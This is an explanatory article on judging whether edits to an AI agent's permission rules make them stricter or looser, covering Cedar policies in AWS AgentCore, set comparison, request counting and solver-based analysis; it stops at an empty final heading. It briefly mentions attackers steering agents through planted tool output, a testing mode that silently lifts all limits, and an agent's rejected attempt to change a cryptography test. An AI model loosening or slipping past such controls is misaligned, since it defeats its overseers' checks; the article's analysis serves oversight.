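# Can we tell whether an edit makes an AI agent's policy stricter or looser?

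## What an agent's policy is and what counts as an edit

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email, changing a file or refunding a customer, and other software carries them out. Its policy is the set of rules about what it may, must or must not do. (Machine learning researchers also use "policy" for the behaviour a system has learned.) People revise these rules often, and somebody usually wants to know whether a revision made the policy stricter, roughly in the sense that the agent may now do less, or looser. That person may be an administrator who has to approve the change, or an outsider who suspects that a company has weakened its safety commitments. A computer can prove the answer for some edits, while for others it is doubtful that there is an answer at all, depending largely on the kind of rule being edited.

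### Rules for software, for the model and for the company

Permission rules are the most mechanical sort. A language model can act on the outside world only by writing a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and its arguments, and ordinary software then runs the call. Permission software checks each call before it runs and either allows or blocks it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such software as part of AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that a model should not be in charge of enforcing its own limits, because it can make up harmful actions and an attacker can steer it with text planted in a tool's output. The permission software returns the same decision for the same request every time.

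Instructions work differently, because the model has to read and apply them. They include the system prompt, which is the text an operator places before a conversation, and project instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which coding agents load at the start of a session. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 such files and found that developers fill them mostly with know-how. Of the files whose content it classified, 75.9% included test procedures and only 14.8% covered security. Behaviour specifications are instructions too, because they are also prose that takes effect through the model. One example is OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how its models behave.

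A project may have several instruction files that disagree. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 code repositories. In the more popular half, 42.2% of the repositories with any instruction file had two or more formats, and 16.1% of the 386 pairs of corresponding sections the researchers compared gave diverging guidance. In Dawarich, a location-history app, AGENTS.md prescribes one tool for checking JavaScript formatting and CLAUDE.md prescribes another. An edit to one of these files can therefore change the rules for one brand of agent without changing them for the others.

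A company's published safety rules bind the company, and they affect its agents only through what it builds and releases. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. The policy changes often. Version 1.0 dates from September 2023, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. These edits also matter outside the company because, according to GovAI, frameworks of this type served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

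Permission rules and instructions can share a single file. GitHub, the code-hosting site, lets developers define recurring agent jobs in a document with a configuration header, which a compiler turns into an executable workflow, and a body of English for the agent to read. In one such file, the header gives the agent write access to issues and limits it to adding three labels, while the body tells it not to post comments. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) analysed 8,575 changes to files like this. Of these, 44.8% touched only the header, 37.8% only the body and 17.3% both, so a reviewer who checked only the headers would have missed more than a third of the changes. Only some of the header changes were about permissions, because the header also holds schedules and model choices.

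### How permission software reaches a decision

A request is one action that the agent proposes, with its arguments and context. AWS's *Policy Overview* follows an agent's request to refund $450 on order 12345 through to the decision. AgentCore assembles the request from a login token, which identifies the user (here "refund-agent"), and the model's tool call, which supplies the tool, the order number and the amount. This difference matters because the model writes the order number and the amount itself but cannot alter the token.

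The software then compares the request with a set of rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for permissions. Each Cedar rule either permits or forbids requests that meet its conditions. The permit rule in the refund example covers this user, this tool and amounts under $500. The software allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. Otherwise it refuses, including when no rule matches.

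That procedure relies on two conventions. The first is the default, which is the decision on a request that no rule matches. In AgentCore, the default is refusal. The second is deny-overrides, which means that a matching prohibition takes precedence over any matching permission. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* justifies writing prohibitions even when the default is refusal, because a forbid rule will still hold if someone later adds a broader permit rule.

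A formal rule can be exact and still not match what its author intended. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a business requirement that limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the Cedar rule printed below it checks for amounts less than 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails the rule even though the requirement allows it.

Whoever writes a policy also chooses whether actions are allowed or denied by default. The clinical agent in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) also runs under Cedar rules, but its base file allows every action, and forbid rules in other files block particular ones. It can therefore use a tool that nobody has written a rule about, while AWS's refund agent cannot. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents, adds a third decision, asking for confirmation, between allowing and denying. The software draws its rules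 from five sources, including fixed safety checks, restrictions for a single run and preset modes, and a user can change some decisions by switching modes without rewriting any rule.

### A refund agent and four edits to its rules

Suppose a shop gives its refund agent the following policy, a slight extension of AWS's example:

- Permit refunds under $500.
- Forbid refunds on flagged accounts.
- Refuse everything else.

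The last line is the default. The line about flagged accounts is an addition, though AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* has similar rules, such as one that blocks a suspended user and an emergency rule that forbids all refunds. A few requests show how the lines combine.

| Request | Rules that match | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $450 refund, ordinary account | permit | allow |
| $450 refund, flagged account | permit and forbid | refuse |
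| $500 refund, ordinary account | none | refuse |
| Change of delivery address | none | refuse |

Now consider four edits, each of which starts from this original policy:

- **(a)** The forbid rule now applies only when the account is flagged and the amount is above $100.
- **(b)** The limit falls to $200, but the agent may make refunds under $1,000 with a manager's approval.
- **(c)** "$500" becomes "a reasonable amount".
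- **(d)** The agent must now report suspected fraud.

Edit (a) adds a condition to a prohibition, so the forbid rule no longer covers a $60 refund on a flagged account. But as AWS points out, an exception to a forbid rule does not permit anything by itself. Whether the refund is allowed depends on the other two lines.

Edit (b) lowers one limit, adds a higher one, and makes the decision depend on whether a manager has approved, a fact the old policy didn't use. The approval could arrive as part of the request, or the software could look for it in the record of the session. AWS's *Temporal policies* has a rule of the second kind, which lets an agent sell shares only if a matching approval came within the previous hour.

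Edit (c) does not work as a Cedar rule. AWS lists almost the same phrase, "when the amount is reasonable", among common mistakes and recommends a dollar figure instead. AgentCore can translate English into Cedar, but a person or a model still has to pick the number. In a system prompt the phrase is usable, and the agent's model interprets it case by case.

Edit (d) is awkward for a different reason. Permit and forbid rules apply to actions that the agent proposes, and when an agent neglects to report fraud, there is no proposed action for them to apply to.

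### Who makes the edits, and what a text comparison shows

In AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a single developer writes a $1,000 refund limit, deploys it, and tests it with refunds of $500 and $2,000. Larger organisations divide this work. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) advertises that security, compliance and operations teams can set the rules for tools without modifying the agent's code. This is convenient, but it also means that the person who edits a rule may know little about how the agent is used.

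Language models edit rules too. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 99 developers who write rules for coding agents and found that 71.7% generate the rules with AI and then refine them. Agents also propose changes to one another's instructions. Khelifi and colleagues describe three agents that maintain the automated tests of .NET, Microsoft's software platform. One reviews the other two agents' work every day and suggests edits to their instructions. After one agent's attempt to modify a cryptography test was rejected, the reviewing agent proposed a rule that such cases go to the people responsible for that code. The rule took effect after human review.

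Some systems let a model change an agent's permission rules while the agent is working. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model writes the rules from the user's task and revises them as information comes in. In the paper's running example, an agent opens an email with a to-do list, and the model proposes access to further tools so that the agent can read other emails and post a summary. In *Trident* (2026), the model can only select rule templates from a library and narrow them. It cannot write a template or widen one. Both designs treat narrowing differently from widening, so both need a way to tell them apart.

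The usual record of an edit is a text comparison, or diff, which lists the lines removed and the lines added. Anthropic publishes one with new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, using the legal term "redline". A diff reliably shows how the wording changed, but it is a poor guide to what the change does. In an example from AWS, a shop permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order contains limited-edition products. An edit adds a condition to the "unless" part, so that the exception applies only if the order also exceeds 200 items. This loosens the policy, even though an extra condition looks like a restriction, because the exception now covers fewer orders. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule excluded, now gets the discount.

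The order of Cedar rules doesn't affect any decision, so an administrator could shuffle a long rule file and produce an enormous diff with no effect. A policy's effect can also change while its wording stays the same. AgentCore has a testing mode in which, as AWS explains, the software logs its decisions but lets every request through. An administrator who switches the refund agent to that mode removes all its limits in practice but leaves the rule file unchanged, so someone who compares only rule files will miss the switch. It makes sense to count the switch as an edit to the policy, along with a change of default or of preset mode.

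Counts of edits have the same weakness if they are based on the text. Cai and colleagues sorted 1,540 rule changes from open-source projects into additions, modifications and deletions. Additions were the most common, but an added rule can be a permission or a prohibition, and developers often correct an agent's mistakes by adding a new "don't". The changes to security rules look more like loosening, since 61.9% of them were deletions. But only 7.24% of the security rules changed, and the percentages work out at 13 deletions among 21 changes, which is too few to support much of a conclusion. Cai and colleagues also suggest that developers drop vague security rules because they make a model over-cautious, and rely on conventional code-checking tools instead. If so, the same unsafe code may still be blocked, but a diff of the instruction file would show only that a security rule had been deleted.

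## Stricter as permitting fewer requests

Comparing which requests each version of a policy allows is more reliable than comparing the versions with a diff. The permitted set of a policy P, written A(P), is the set of all requests that P allows. *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) defines this set for cloud permissions, which follow the same deny-overrides convention as AgentCore. Comparing two versions of a policy then means comparing their permitted sets, and only four results are possible.

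| Result | Condition | Example, starting from the refund policy |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | A(new) = A(old) | List the forbid rule before the permit rule |
| Stricter | A(new) ⊂ A(old) | Lower the limit from $500 to $200 |
| Looser | A(new) ⊃ A(old) | Edit (a), which exempts refunds of up to $100 from the ban on flagged accounts |
| Incomparable | Each set contains a request that the other lacks | Edit (b), which lowers the limit but adds a higher one for approved refunds |

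The symbol ⊂ means that the set on the left lies inside the set on the right and is smaller.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a tool that compares Cedar policies and sorts edits into the same four classes. In its example, a photo-sharing app lets people view and comment on photos they own and on any public PNG or JPEG file. To make the policy tidier without changing its effect, a developer splits this rule into three shorter ones, the last of which forbids access to private files. The new version is stricter because the prohibition overrides the owners' permission, and people can no longer see their own private photos.

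### Why some edits have no direction

Edit (b) cuts the refund limit to $200 but lets the agent refund anything under $1,000 with a manager's approval. We can see its effect by considering every whole-dollar amount from $1 to $1,000, on an ordinary or a flagged account, with or without approval. That makes 1,000 × 2 × 2 = 4,000 requests.

| Requests | Number | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
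| Ordinary account, $1–199 | 398 | allow | allow |
| Ordinary account, $200–499, approved | 300 | allow | allow |
| Ordinary account, $200–499, not approved | 300 | allow | refuse |
| Ordinary account, $500–999, approved | 500 | refuse | allow |
| Ordinary account, $500–999, not approved | 500 | refuse | refuse |
| Ordinary account, $1,000 | 2 | refuse | refuse |
| Flagged account, any amount | 2,000 | refuse | refuse |

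The old policy permits 998 of these requests and the new one permits 1,198. The new policy permits 500 requests that the old one refused and refuses 300 that the old one permitted, so neither set of permitted requests contains the other.

Set inclusion is a partial order, meaning that it ranks some pairs of sets but not others. If an edit adds some requests to the set a policy permits and removes others, neither the old set nor the new one contains the other, so inclusion doesn't rank the two versions.

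"Incomparable" is a definite finding, and two requests are enough to prove it. Only the new policy allows a $600 refund with approval, and only the old one allows a $300 refund without it. More analysis could find further examples, but it could not change this result. "Unknown" is the right word for other cases, such as when a comparison program runs out of time or nobody can say which decision a rule gives.

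Two stricter edits in a row always produce a stricter policy, but after an incomparable edit, the overall direction depends on the next edit. If the shop follows edit (b) by restoring the $500 limit for unapproved refunds, the final policy is looser than the original, but if it drops the approval route instead, the final policy is stricter.

An incomparable edit can also be clearly stricter or looser within each part of the request space. Edit (b) is looser for approved requests, since the number permitted rises from 499 to 999 and nothing drops out. It is stricter for unapproved requests, where the number permitted falls from 499 to 199. Someone signing off on the edit will learn more from those two results than from the word "incomparable". AWS's tool similarly gives a separate result for each combination of user type, action and resource type.

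### What has to stay fixed during a comparison

The result depends on which requests are possible. If the shop sells nothing for more than $499, edit (b) is stricter, because the refunds it would newly permit never come up. Adding possible requests can change the result from "stricter" to "incomparable", but never to "looser", because the requests that the edit newly refuses are still possible.

The comparison therefore misses any access that the space leaves out. In AgentCore, AWS applies policies only to tools that the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. MCP can also supply ready-made prompts and resources, such as documents, which AgentCore always allows. Showing that two AgentCore policies are equivalent on every tool call would not show an administrator which documents the agent can read.

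The comparison also needs a fixed default, because an empty rule file is the strictest possible policy if the default is to refuse, as in AgentCore, and the loosest if the default is to allow.

Conditions also refer to data outside the rules. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* has examples that depend on who is calling, the values in the tool call, the time of day, what happened earlier in the session, and scores from guardrails, which are filters for things like harmful content and planted instructions. The simplest way to handle such data is to treat it as part of the request, as the table does with flagged accounts. If the shop flags another 50 customers overnight, A(P) stays the same, although more of the requests that arrive will now fall in the refused part of the table. Guardrail scores can be treated the same way, but then if the supplier updates the guardrail and scores fall, the comparison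 gives "equivalent" even though the agent can do more than before. To detect this change, a reviewer has to treat the text being scored as part of the request and the guardrail as part of the policy.

Policies are harder to compare this way when a rule depends on earlier events in the session, because the natural thing to compare is then a whole sequence of actions. InfoQ (2026) reports that Cedar's formal analysis isn't available for AWS's rules of this kind.

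### How a new tool loosens an unchanged policy

An agent's tools can change without anyone editing the rules. AgentCore derives the terms its policies can use from the list of tools on the agent's gateway, and AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that each tool becomes one action. A Cedar rule that leaves the user, action and resource open covers every tool on that list. AWS's *Common policy patterns* uses a prohibition of this kind as an emergency stop, and a permission can be written the same way.

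Suppose an agent has a refund tool and a tool for changing delivery addresses, and its only rule permits everything. If a developer adds a third tool that deletes customer accounts, the policy becomes looser even though its text hasn't changed, because the agent can now delete accounts.

Comparing permitted sets can miss this loosening. If a reviewer evaluates both yesterday's and today's rules over today's three tools, both versions allow everything and the result is "equivalent". The loosening appears only when the reviewer pairs each version with the tools that existed at the time, because A in effect depends on both the rules and the tools.

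Rules that name their tools are safer in this respect, since the shop's refund policy would block the new deletion tool by default. Nobody can permit a tool by name before it exists either, because AgentCore rejects any rule about a tool that doesn't exist yet. AWS's *Policy create and update* shows this with a permit rule for a "nonExistentTool".

A broad permission with exceptions carries the same risk as "allow everything". IAM, the permission system for AWS's cloud services, has an element called NotAction that matches every action except those listed. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* gives an example that allows every action in every AWS service except IAM, and warns that such rules could grant more than the author intended. A policy like that becomes looser each time AWS launches a service.

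### Decisions between refusing and allowing

Some software can also ask a human before it carries out a request. The comparison extends to this case if refusing ranks lowest, asking ranks next and allowing ranks highest. A new policy is then stricter if no request gets a higher-ranked decision than before and at least one gets a lower-ranked one.

Edit (b) can take this form if the software itself asks a manager about each doubtful refund, instead of looking for an existing approval. Approval is then no longer part of the request, which leaves 2,000 requests. The old policy allowed 499 of them and refused the rest. The new one gives "allow" for 199, "ask" for 800 and "refuse" for 1,001. The edit is still incomparable, because 300 requests move down from "allow" to "ask" and 500 move up from "refuse" to "ask".

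The set of requests that the agent can carry out on its own shrinks from 499 to 199, while the set that it can carry out at all, with or without a human, grows from 499 to 999. A policy with three ordered decisions becomes stricter exactly when at least one of these sets shrinks and neither gains a member. Which set matters more depends on the manager. If the manager approves every request, "ask" works much like "allow", and if nobody answers, it works like "refuse".

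Other decisions can't be ranked in a single order. XACML, a standard language for access policies, has four results: permit, deny, "not applicable" when a policy doesn't cover the request, and "indeterminate" when an error occurs. Hughes and Bultan (2008), in *Automated Verification of Access Control Policies Using a SAT Solver*, describe each policy by three sets of requests: those it permits, those it denies and those that cause an error. All other requests are "not applicable". They define a separate ordering for each set. In the ordering by permits, for instance, one policy comes below another if the second permits every request that the first does, regardless of denials and errors.

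If a policy could only permit or refuse requests, a single ordering by strictness would be enough, because any request it stopped permitting would be refused. But with four possible decisions, an edit can change denials to "not applicable" without changing which requests are permitted.

Hughes and Bultan show why the denied set should be checked separately. Their example policy lets people vote if they are at least 18 and have not already voted. They combine it with a second policy, which lets people see the current results, so that a request is permitted if either policy permits it. Then they test whether the combined policy still denies every voter under 18. The test fails for a 17-year-old who has already voted and who asks, in a single request, both to vote and to see the results. The second policy permits this request because it includes asking for the results, and that permission overrides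 the first policy's age limit.

Whether "not applicable" amounts to a refusal depends on the software that acts on the result. *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (Margheri, Masi and colleagues, 2016) lets the designer choose between deny-biased enforcement, which refuses anything the policy does not clearly permit, and permit-biased enforcement, which allows anything the policy does not clearly deny. Under deny-biased enforcement, whether an edit is stricter depends only on which requests the policy permits. Under permit-biased enforcement, the agent can do anything the policy does not deny, so an edit that turns denials into "not applicable" is looser even though the policy itself permits nothing new. The same edit can matter under deny-biased enforcement if the policy is part of a larger one, because a denial may override the other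 parts, while "not applicable" leaves the decision to them.

### Measuring permissiveness by counting requests

Some people find a partial order unsatisfying because they want to know which policy is more permissive overall and by how much. Eiers and colleagues, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, define the permissiveness of a policy as the number of requests it allows, which makes it possible to rank any two policies. When neither permitted set contains the other, they suggest using the totals to find which policy is "objectively more permissive". By this standard, edit (b) makes the policy looser because it raises the number of allowed requests from 998 to 1,198. Dividing each total by the number of possible requests gives the chance that the policy allows a request picked at random, which rises from about 25% to 30%.

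Real policies cover far too many requests to list, so their program, Quacky, counts them indirectly. It first translates the policy into a logical formula that is true of exactly the requests the policy allows. It then adds constraints to rule out requests that make no sense, such as one that applies an action for listing a storage folder's contents to a virtual machine. It passes the formula to a model counter, a program that computes how many combinations of values make a formula true. The model counter builds an automaton, a kind of flow chart that reads text one character at a time and accepts only text that fits the formula, and counts the paths through it up to a maximum length. In one test, Quacky counted 2.2 trillion requests within a second. An ordinary solver that looked for the requests one at a time had found 3,125 when it reached the 20-minute limit.

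Eiers and colleagues also made 546 altered versions of 29 policies that users had posted on AWS forums. They chose changes that usually loosen a policy: removing conditions, replacing lists with wildcards and turning prohibitions into permissions. Even so, 50 of the altered versions were stricter than the original, while 308 were looser, 156 were equivalent and 32 were incomparable. Edits people really make are not selected this way, so the share that are incomparable could be very different from the 6% found here.

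Counting is most useful when the policy's author has a number in mind. In one forum case, a user wanted to open a storage folder to a specific set of people. The suggested policy listed three identifiers, one of which ended in a wildcard, and Quacky counted about 84 billion possible identifiers that would get access. Without the wildcard line, the count was two. Those two are a subset of the original set, so removing the line clearly makes the policy stricter, and the count adds the size of the change.

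Counts are much less reliable for incomparable policies, because they depend on which requests the analyst considers possible. Suppose the shop's most expensive item costs $700, so no refund can exceed that amount. Edit (b) then newly permits only 201 requests, while still newly refusing 300. The edit therefore lowers the number of permitted requests from 998 to 899, which makes it stricter by count where it was looser before, although it is incomparable by inclusion in both cases.

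Eiers and colleagues showed how large this effect can be when they compared two built-in roles for Microsoft's cloud storage, one for reading data and one for owning it. When they left out the constraints on which actions fit which resources, the owner role allowed about 10⁴⁶² times as many requests as the reader role. With the constraints, it allowed 11 times as many. The second figure is better because it includes the constraints, but it still counts every possible file name up to a maximum length. They point out that an analyst who knows which files an organisation has can add them as a further constraint. That would make the counts more meaningful, though they would then change whenever someone saved a new file.

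Counting also gives every request the same importance. In December 2021, AWS widened the permissions of the automated systems behind its customer support and inadvertently included GetObject, the action that reads the contents of stored files. After users raised concerns, AWS removed it. Eiers and colleagues modelled simplified versions of the three policies:

| Version | Actions | Requests allowed |
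|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
| After the change | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| After the correction | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |

The 22 extra actions that AWS kept multiplied the count by more than 10⁶⁶, while GetObject, the action that alarmed people, raised it by a quarter. Eiers and colleagues describe GetObject's effect as almost an order of magnitude, which their own figures do not support. The figures do show that the count depends on which action AWS removes, since removing DescribeJob instead of GetObject leaves the total at 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵. But this is probably because GetObject applies to stored files, which can have an enormous number of names. The policy also includes GetObjectLegalHold, which only looks up whether a file is under a legal hold. It applies to files as well, so it presumably adds about as much to the count as permission to read them.

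The refund agent has the same problem on a small scale. Edit (a) newly permits 200 requests, namely refunds of $1 to $100 on flagged accounts, with or without approval. That brings the total number of permitted requests to 1,198, the same as for edit (b). But edit (a) lets the agent refund flagged accounts without approval, while every refund that edit (b) newly permits needs a manager's approval. The count leaves out this difference, which is most of what the shop would want to know.

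### Weighting requests by harm

The obvious fix is to give each request r a weight w(r) for the harm it could do, and to add up the weights of the permitted requests instead of counting them. Counting is the special case in which every weight is 1. With weights, one dangerous permission could outweigh a million harmless ones, and a high enough weight on GetObject would make AWS's mistake stand out.

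If no weight is negative, the weighted total never contradicts inclusion, because a policy that permits a subset of the old requests cannot have a higher total. For an incomparable edit, however, some weights make the total rise and others make it fall. Edit (b) is looser if all the weight is on the $600 refund with approval, and stricter if it is all on the $300 refund without approval. Incomparable edits are therefore the only ones whose direction depends on how much each request matters.

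More realistic weights lead to the same difficulty. Suppose approval multiplies the harm of a refund by a fraction k, because the manager catches some of the bad ones. If all unapproved refunds count equally, the old policy scores 499 + 499k and the new one 199 + 999k, so the new score is higher if k is above 0.6. If each refund is also weighted by its amount, the threshold drops to about 0.28, because the newly permitted refunds are the large ones. Two managers could therefore agree that approval halves the harm but disagree about the direction of the edit, because one cares about the number of bad refunds and the other about the money.

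Whoever chooses these weights has to put different kinds of harm on one scale, such as a lost $500 and a leaked home address. In practice, people use rough categories. PolicyLayer, a company that sells software for filtering agents' tool calls, labels one refund tool "critical risk" and recommends blocking it unless a human explicitly approves. That is reasonable advice for setting up an agent, but the label applies to the whole tool. It is the same for a $5 refund as for a $900 one, so it would not help with edit (b).

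A weight should also reflect how often a request occurs, and the edit itself can change that. Managers had no reason to approve refunds under the old policy, because approval made no difference, but they do under the new one, so an estimate of approved refunds based on the shop's past records would be far too low. Frequencies are even less useful if an attacker is steering the agent, because the attacker will pick the most damaging request available. The shop might then prefer to compare the worst request that each policy permits. Edit (b) lowers the largest refund the agent can make without approval from $499 to $199 and raises the largest with approval from $499 to $999, so the answer still depends on how much the shop trusts its managers.

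Adding up weights also assumes that the harm of each request is independent of the others. Reading a customer's file and sending an email may each be harmless, but an agent that can do both can leak the file. The weights have to be non-negative too, which means that permitting a request never makes things safer. That is usually true of refunds, but it would be false of a tool that freezes a compromised account. Forbidding the agent to use that tool makes the policy stricter but leaves the customer worse protected.

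## How software finds the difference between two access-control policies

Set inclusion avoids these arguments about weights, but it requires checking whether one permitted set lies inside the other. A script could list all 4,000 requests in the refund example, but real policies can allow trillions. Sometimes the wording of an edit is enough to rule out one direction. When it isn't, a program can translate both versions into logic and search for a request that one allows and the other denies.

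### When the wording of an edit gives its direction

Under Cedar's deny-overrides convention, making a permit rule match more requests can only enlarge the permitted set, and making a forbid rule match more requests can only shrink it. This settles a good deal about simple edits:

| Edit | To a permit rule | To a forbid rule |
|---|---|---|
| Add the rule | never stricter | never looser |
| Delete the rule | never looser | never stricter |
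| Add a condition that must also hold | never looser | never stricter |
| Remove such a condition | never stricter | never looser |

Edit (a) adds a condition to a forbid rule, so it can't make the policy stricter. Deleting a forbid rule can't either. For example, deleting AWS's emergency stop restores everything that the permit rules allow.

The table has "never stricter" instead of "looser" because an edit may have no effect. If someone adds a rule that permits refunds under $300, the refund policy stays the same because the existing permit rule already covers them. A new permit rule for flagged accounts would also have no effect, because the forbid rule would still block them. A reviewer has to read the other rules to tell such cases from a real loosening.

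Negations make it harder to tell from the wording whether an edit is stricter or looser. A Cedar condition can begin with "when" or "unless", and adding a requirement to an "unless" clause has the opposite effect from adding it to a "when" clause, as in the bulk-discount example. Each further "not" reverses the effect again. An edit that changes several rules may also combine changes with opposite effects. Edit (b) lowers the limit in one permit rule, which never makes the policy looser, and adds another permit rule, which never makes it stricter, so the table can't be used to classify the edit as a whole.

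Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006), in *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*, describe a kind of language in which additions are easier to judge. Suppose that ⊕ is a way of combining rules, such as deny-overrides, and that refusing a request ranks below granting it. They call ⊕ monotonic if, for all rules p₁, …, pₙ and p′ and every request q,

⊕(p₁, …, pₙ)(q) ≤ ⊕(p₁, …, pᵢ, p′, pᵢ₊₁, …, pₙ)(q).

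A way of combining rules is monotonic if adding a rule never turns a grant into a refusal, and a language is monotonic if all its ways of combining rules are. Permit-overrides, under which a matching permission overrides any prohibition, is monotonic. So is any language that has no prohibitions and grants a request when at least one permission matches. If an edit to a policy in a monotonic language only adds rules, a reviewer knows that the policy has not become stricter.

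Deny-overrides and first-applicable, under which the first matching rule decides, are not monotonic, because adding a rule can take away access. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi's counterexample is a policy that lets everyone use a log. If an administrator inserts a rule above it that denies doctors, doctors lose their access. Cedar isn't monotonic for the same reason, which is unavoidable if prohibitions must always hold.

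Under first-applicable, where the software stops at the first rule that matches, reordering the rules can change a decision even if no rule is edited. If the refund policy listed its permit rule above its forbid rule, the agent could refund $450 on a flagged account, and swapping the two rules would block that refund.

The table also relies on each rule giving its own decision, which the software then combines with the others. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi call this independent composition and show that it fails for some languages based on first-order logic, where the software works out what follows from all the rules together. Suppose a policy in the logical language they define lets students read a log and forbids them to edit it. If someone adds a rule that lets students edit the log, the rules contradict each other whenever a student makes a request. Everything follows from a contradiction,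 so the policy implies both that the student may read the log and that the student may not. The language treats this as an error and refuses the request, so adding permission to edit has removed permission to read.

### Two questions for a solver

A comparison by program starts by translating each version into a formula that is true of exactly the requests the version allows. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, give the general form for a policy with deny-overrides and a default of refusal:

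(permit₁ or permit₂ or …) and not (forbid₁ or forbid₂ or …)

Each term stands for the conditions of one rule. The program then passes questions about the two formulas to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. The solver takes a formula about things like numbers and text and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none.

To compare two versions of a policy, software only needs to check whether the new version allows any request that the old one refuses, and whether the old version allows any request that the new one refuses.

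| Does the new version allow anything that the old one refuses? | Does the old version allow anything that the new one refuses? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | equivalent |
| no | yes | stricter |
| yes | no | looser |
| yes | yes | incomparable |

Edit (a) makes a good example because the formulas are short. In Cedar, the new version looks roughly like this, in a simplified form of AWS's refund rule that leaves out the user and the gateway:

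```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.flagged && context.input.amount > 100 };
```

The symbol && means "and". In the old version, the forbid rule's condition is only `context.input.flagged`. If x is the amount and F means that the account is flagged, the two formulas for refund requests are:

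- old: x < 500 and not F
- new: x < 500 and not (F and x > 100)

To find anything that the edit newly permits, the solver looks for values that make the new formula true and the old one false. The new formula requires x to be below 500. With x below 500, the old formula can be false only if F is true. And if F is true, the new formula holds only if x is at most 100. The question therefore reduces to

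F and x ≤ 100,

which is easy to satisfy, for example with F true and x = 50. This gives a witness, a concrete request on which the two versions give different decisions. Here it is a $50 refund on a flagged account. A reviewer doesn't have to trust the solver about it, because running both versions on that request will confirm the difference.

The reverse question is whether any request makes the old formula true and the new one false. The old formula requires x < 500 and not F. With x below 500, the new formula can be false only if F is true and x is above 100. But F can't be both true and false, so no such request exists. The edit allows new requests and blocks none that were allowed before, so it makes the policy looser.

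The "no" is the more valuable answer, because testing can't establish it. Cedar stores whole numbers in 64 bits, so there are about 18 quintillion possible amounts, and the proof covers all of them. Tests can also easily miss the "yes". Both versions give the same result for every refund on an ordinary account, and both refuse $450 on a flagged account, so a tester would notice the edit only by trying a small refund on a flagged account.

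The witness a solver returns need not be typical. AWS maps a tool's integer inputs to Cedar's integer type, which includes negative numbers, so the solver could just as well return a refund of −$7. The rule "amount < 500" does permit negative refunds. The shop could exclude them by adding a lower limit to the permit rule.

The formulas also have to describe the whole policy. If a reviewer compared only the old and new forbid rules from edit (a), the result would be "equivalent", because a policy with only forbid rules refuses every request by default. Cedar's documentation warns about this, and Cedar has separate functions that compare which requests two individual rules match. Those functions would show that the new forbid rule matches fewer requests than the old one, but the reviewer would still need the permit rule to know whether the policy allows any refunds.

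### Margrave's decision diagrams

Researchers compared policies this way well before AI agents existed. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, a program for policies written in a part of XACML. Margrave computes every difference between two versions of a policy, instead of asking a solver for one at a time.

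Margrave turns each policy into a decision diagram, which works like a flow chart of yes/no questions, such as whether the requester is a faculty member or whether the action is assigning a grade. Each path ends in a decision. Margrave puts the questions in a fixed order, merges identical parts of the diagram and leaves out questions that don't affect the decision. As a result, two policies that give the same decisions have the same diagram, even if they are written differently.

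To compare two versions, Margrave follows both diagrams at once and labels the end of each path with a pair of decisions, such as "not applicable before, permit after". Each version has four possible outcomes, which makes sixteen pairs. The outcomes are permit, deny, "not applicable" and "excluded", which marks combinations the user has ruled out as impossible.

Fisler and colleagues demonstrate this on a university's grading rules. Faculty members can view and assign internal and external grades, and students can receive external ones. The university then adds teaching assistants, who should be able to handle internal grades but not external ones. A careless policy author gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight changes, all from "not applicable" to "permit", and four of them involve external grades, which the edit was not meant to affect.

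The user can also query the list of changes. Brown University's *The impact of adding TAs* shows how to test whether any change involves external grades. This condition applies to the edit, so administrators need to say only what that edit should leave alone. That is much easier than writing down everything the policy ought to satisfy, which few of them can do.

Margrave is fast once it has built the diagrams. Fisler and colleagues tried it on Continue, a web application for managing academic conferences, whose rules needed 50 yes/no variables. Translating the policy took about two seconds on a 2005 computer, and computing a change took two milliseconds. In the worst case, a diagram's size grows exponentially with the number of variables, though they report that this is uncommon in practice.

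The restriction to yes/no questions is a bigger problem for rules like the refund agent's. Margrave leaves out other data types and complex conditions. A user could enter "above $100" and "below $500" as separate variables, but the diagram would then include an impossible refund that is neither, unless the user excluded that combination by hand. An SMT solver can do the arithmetic needed to exclude it automatically.

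### Zelkova and text patterns

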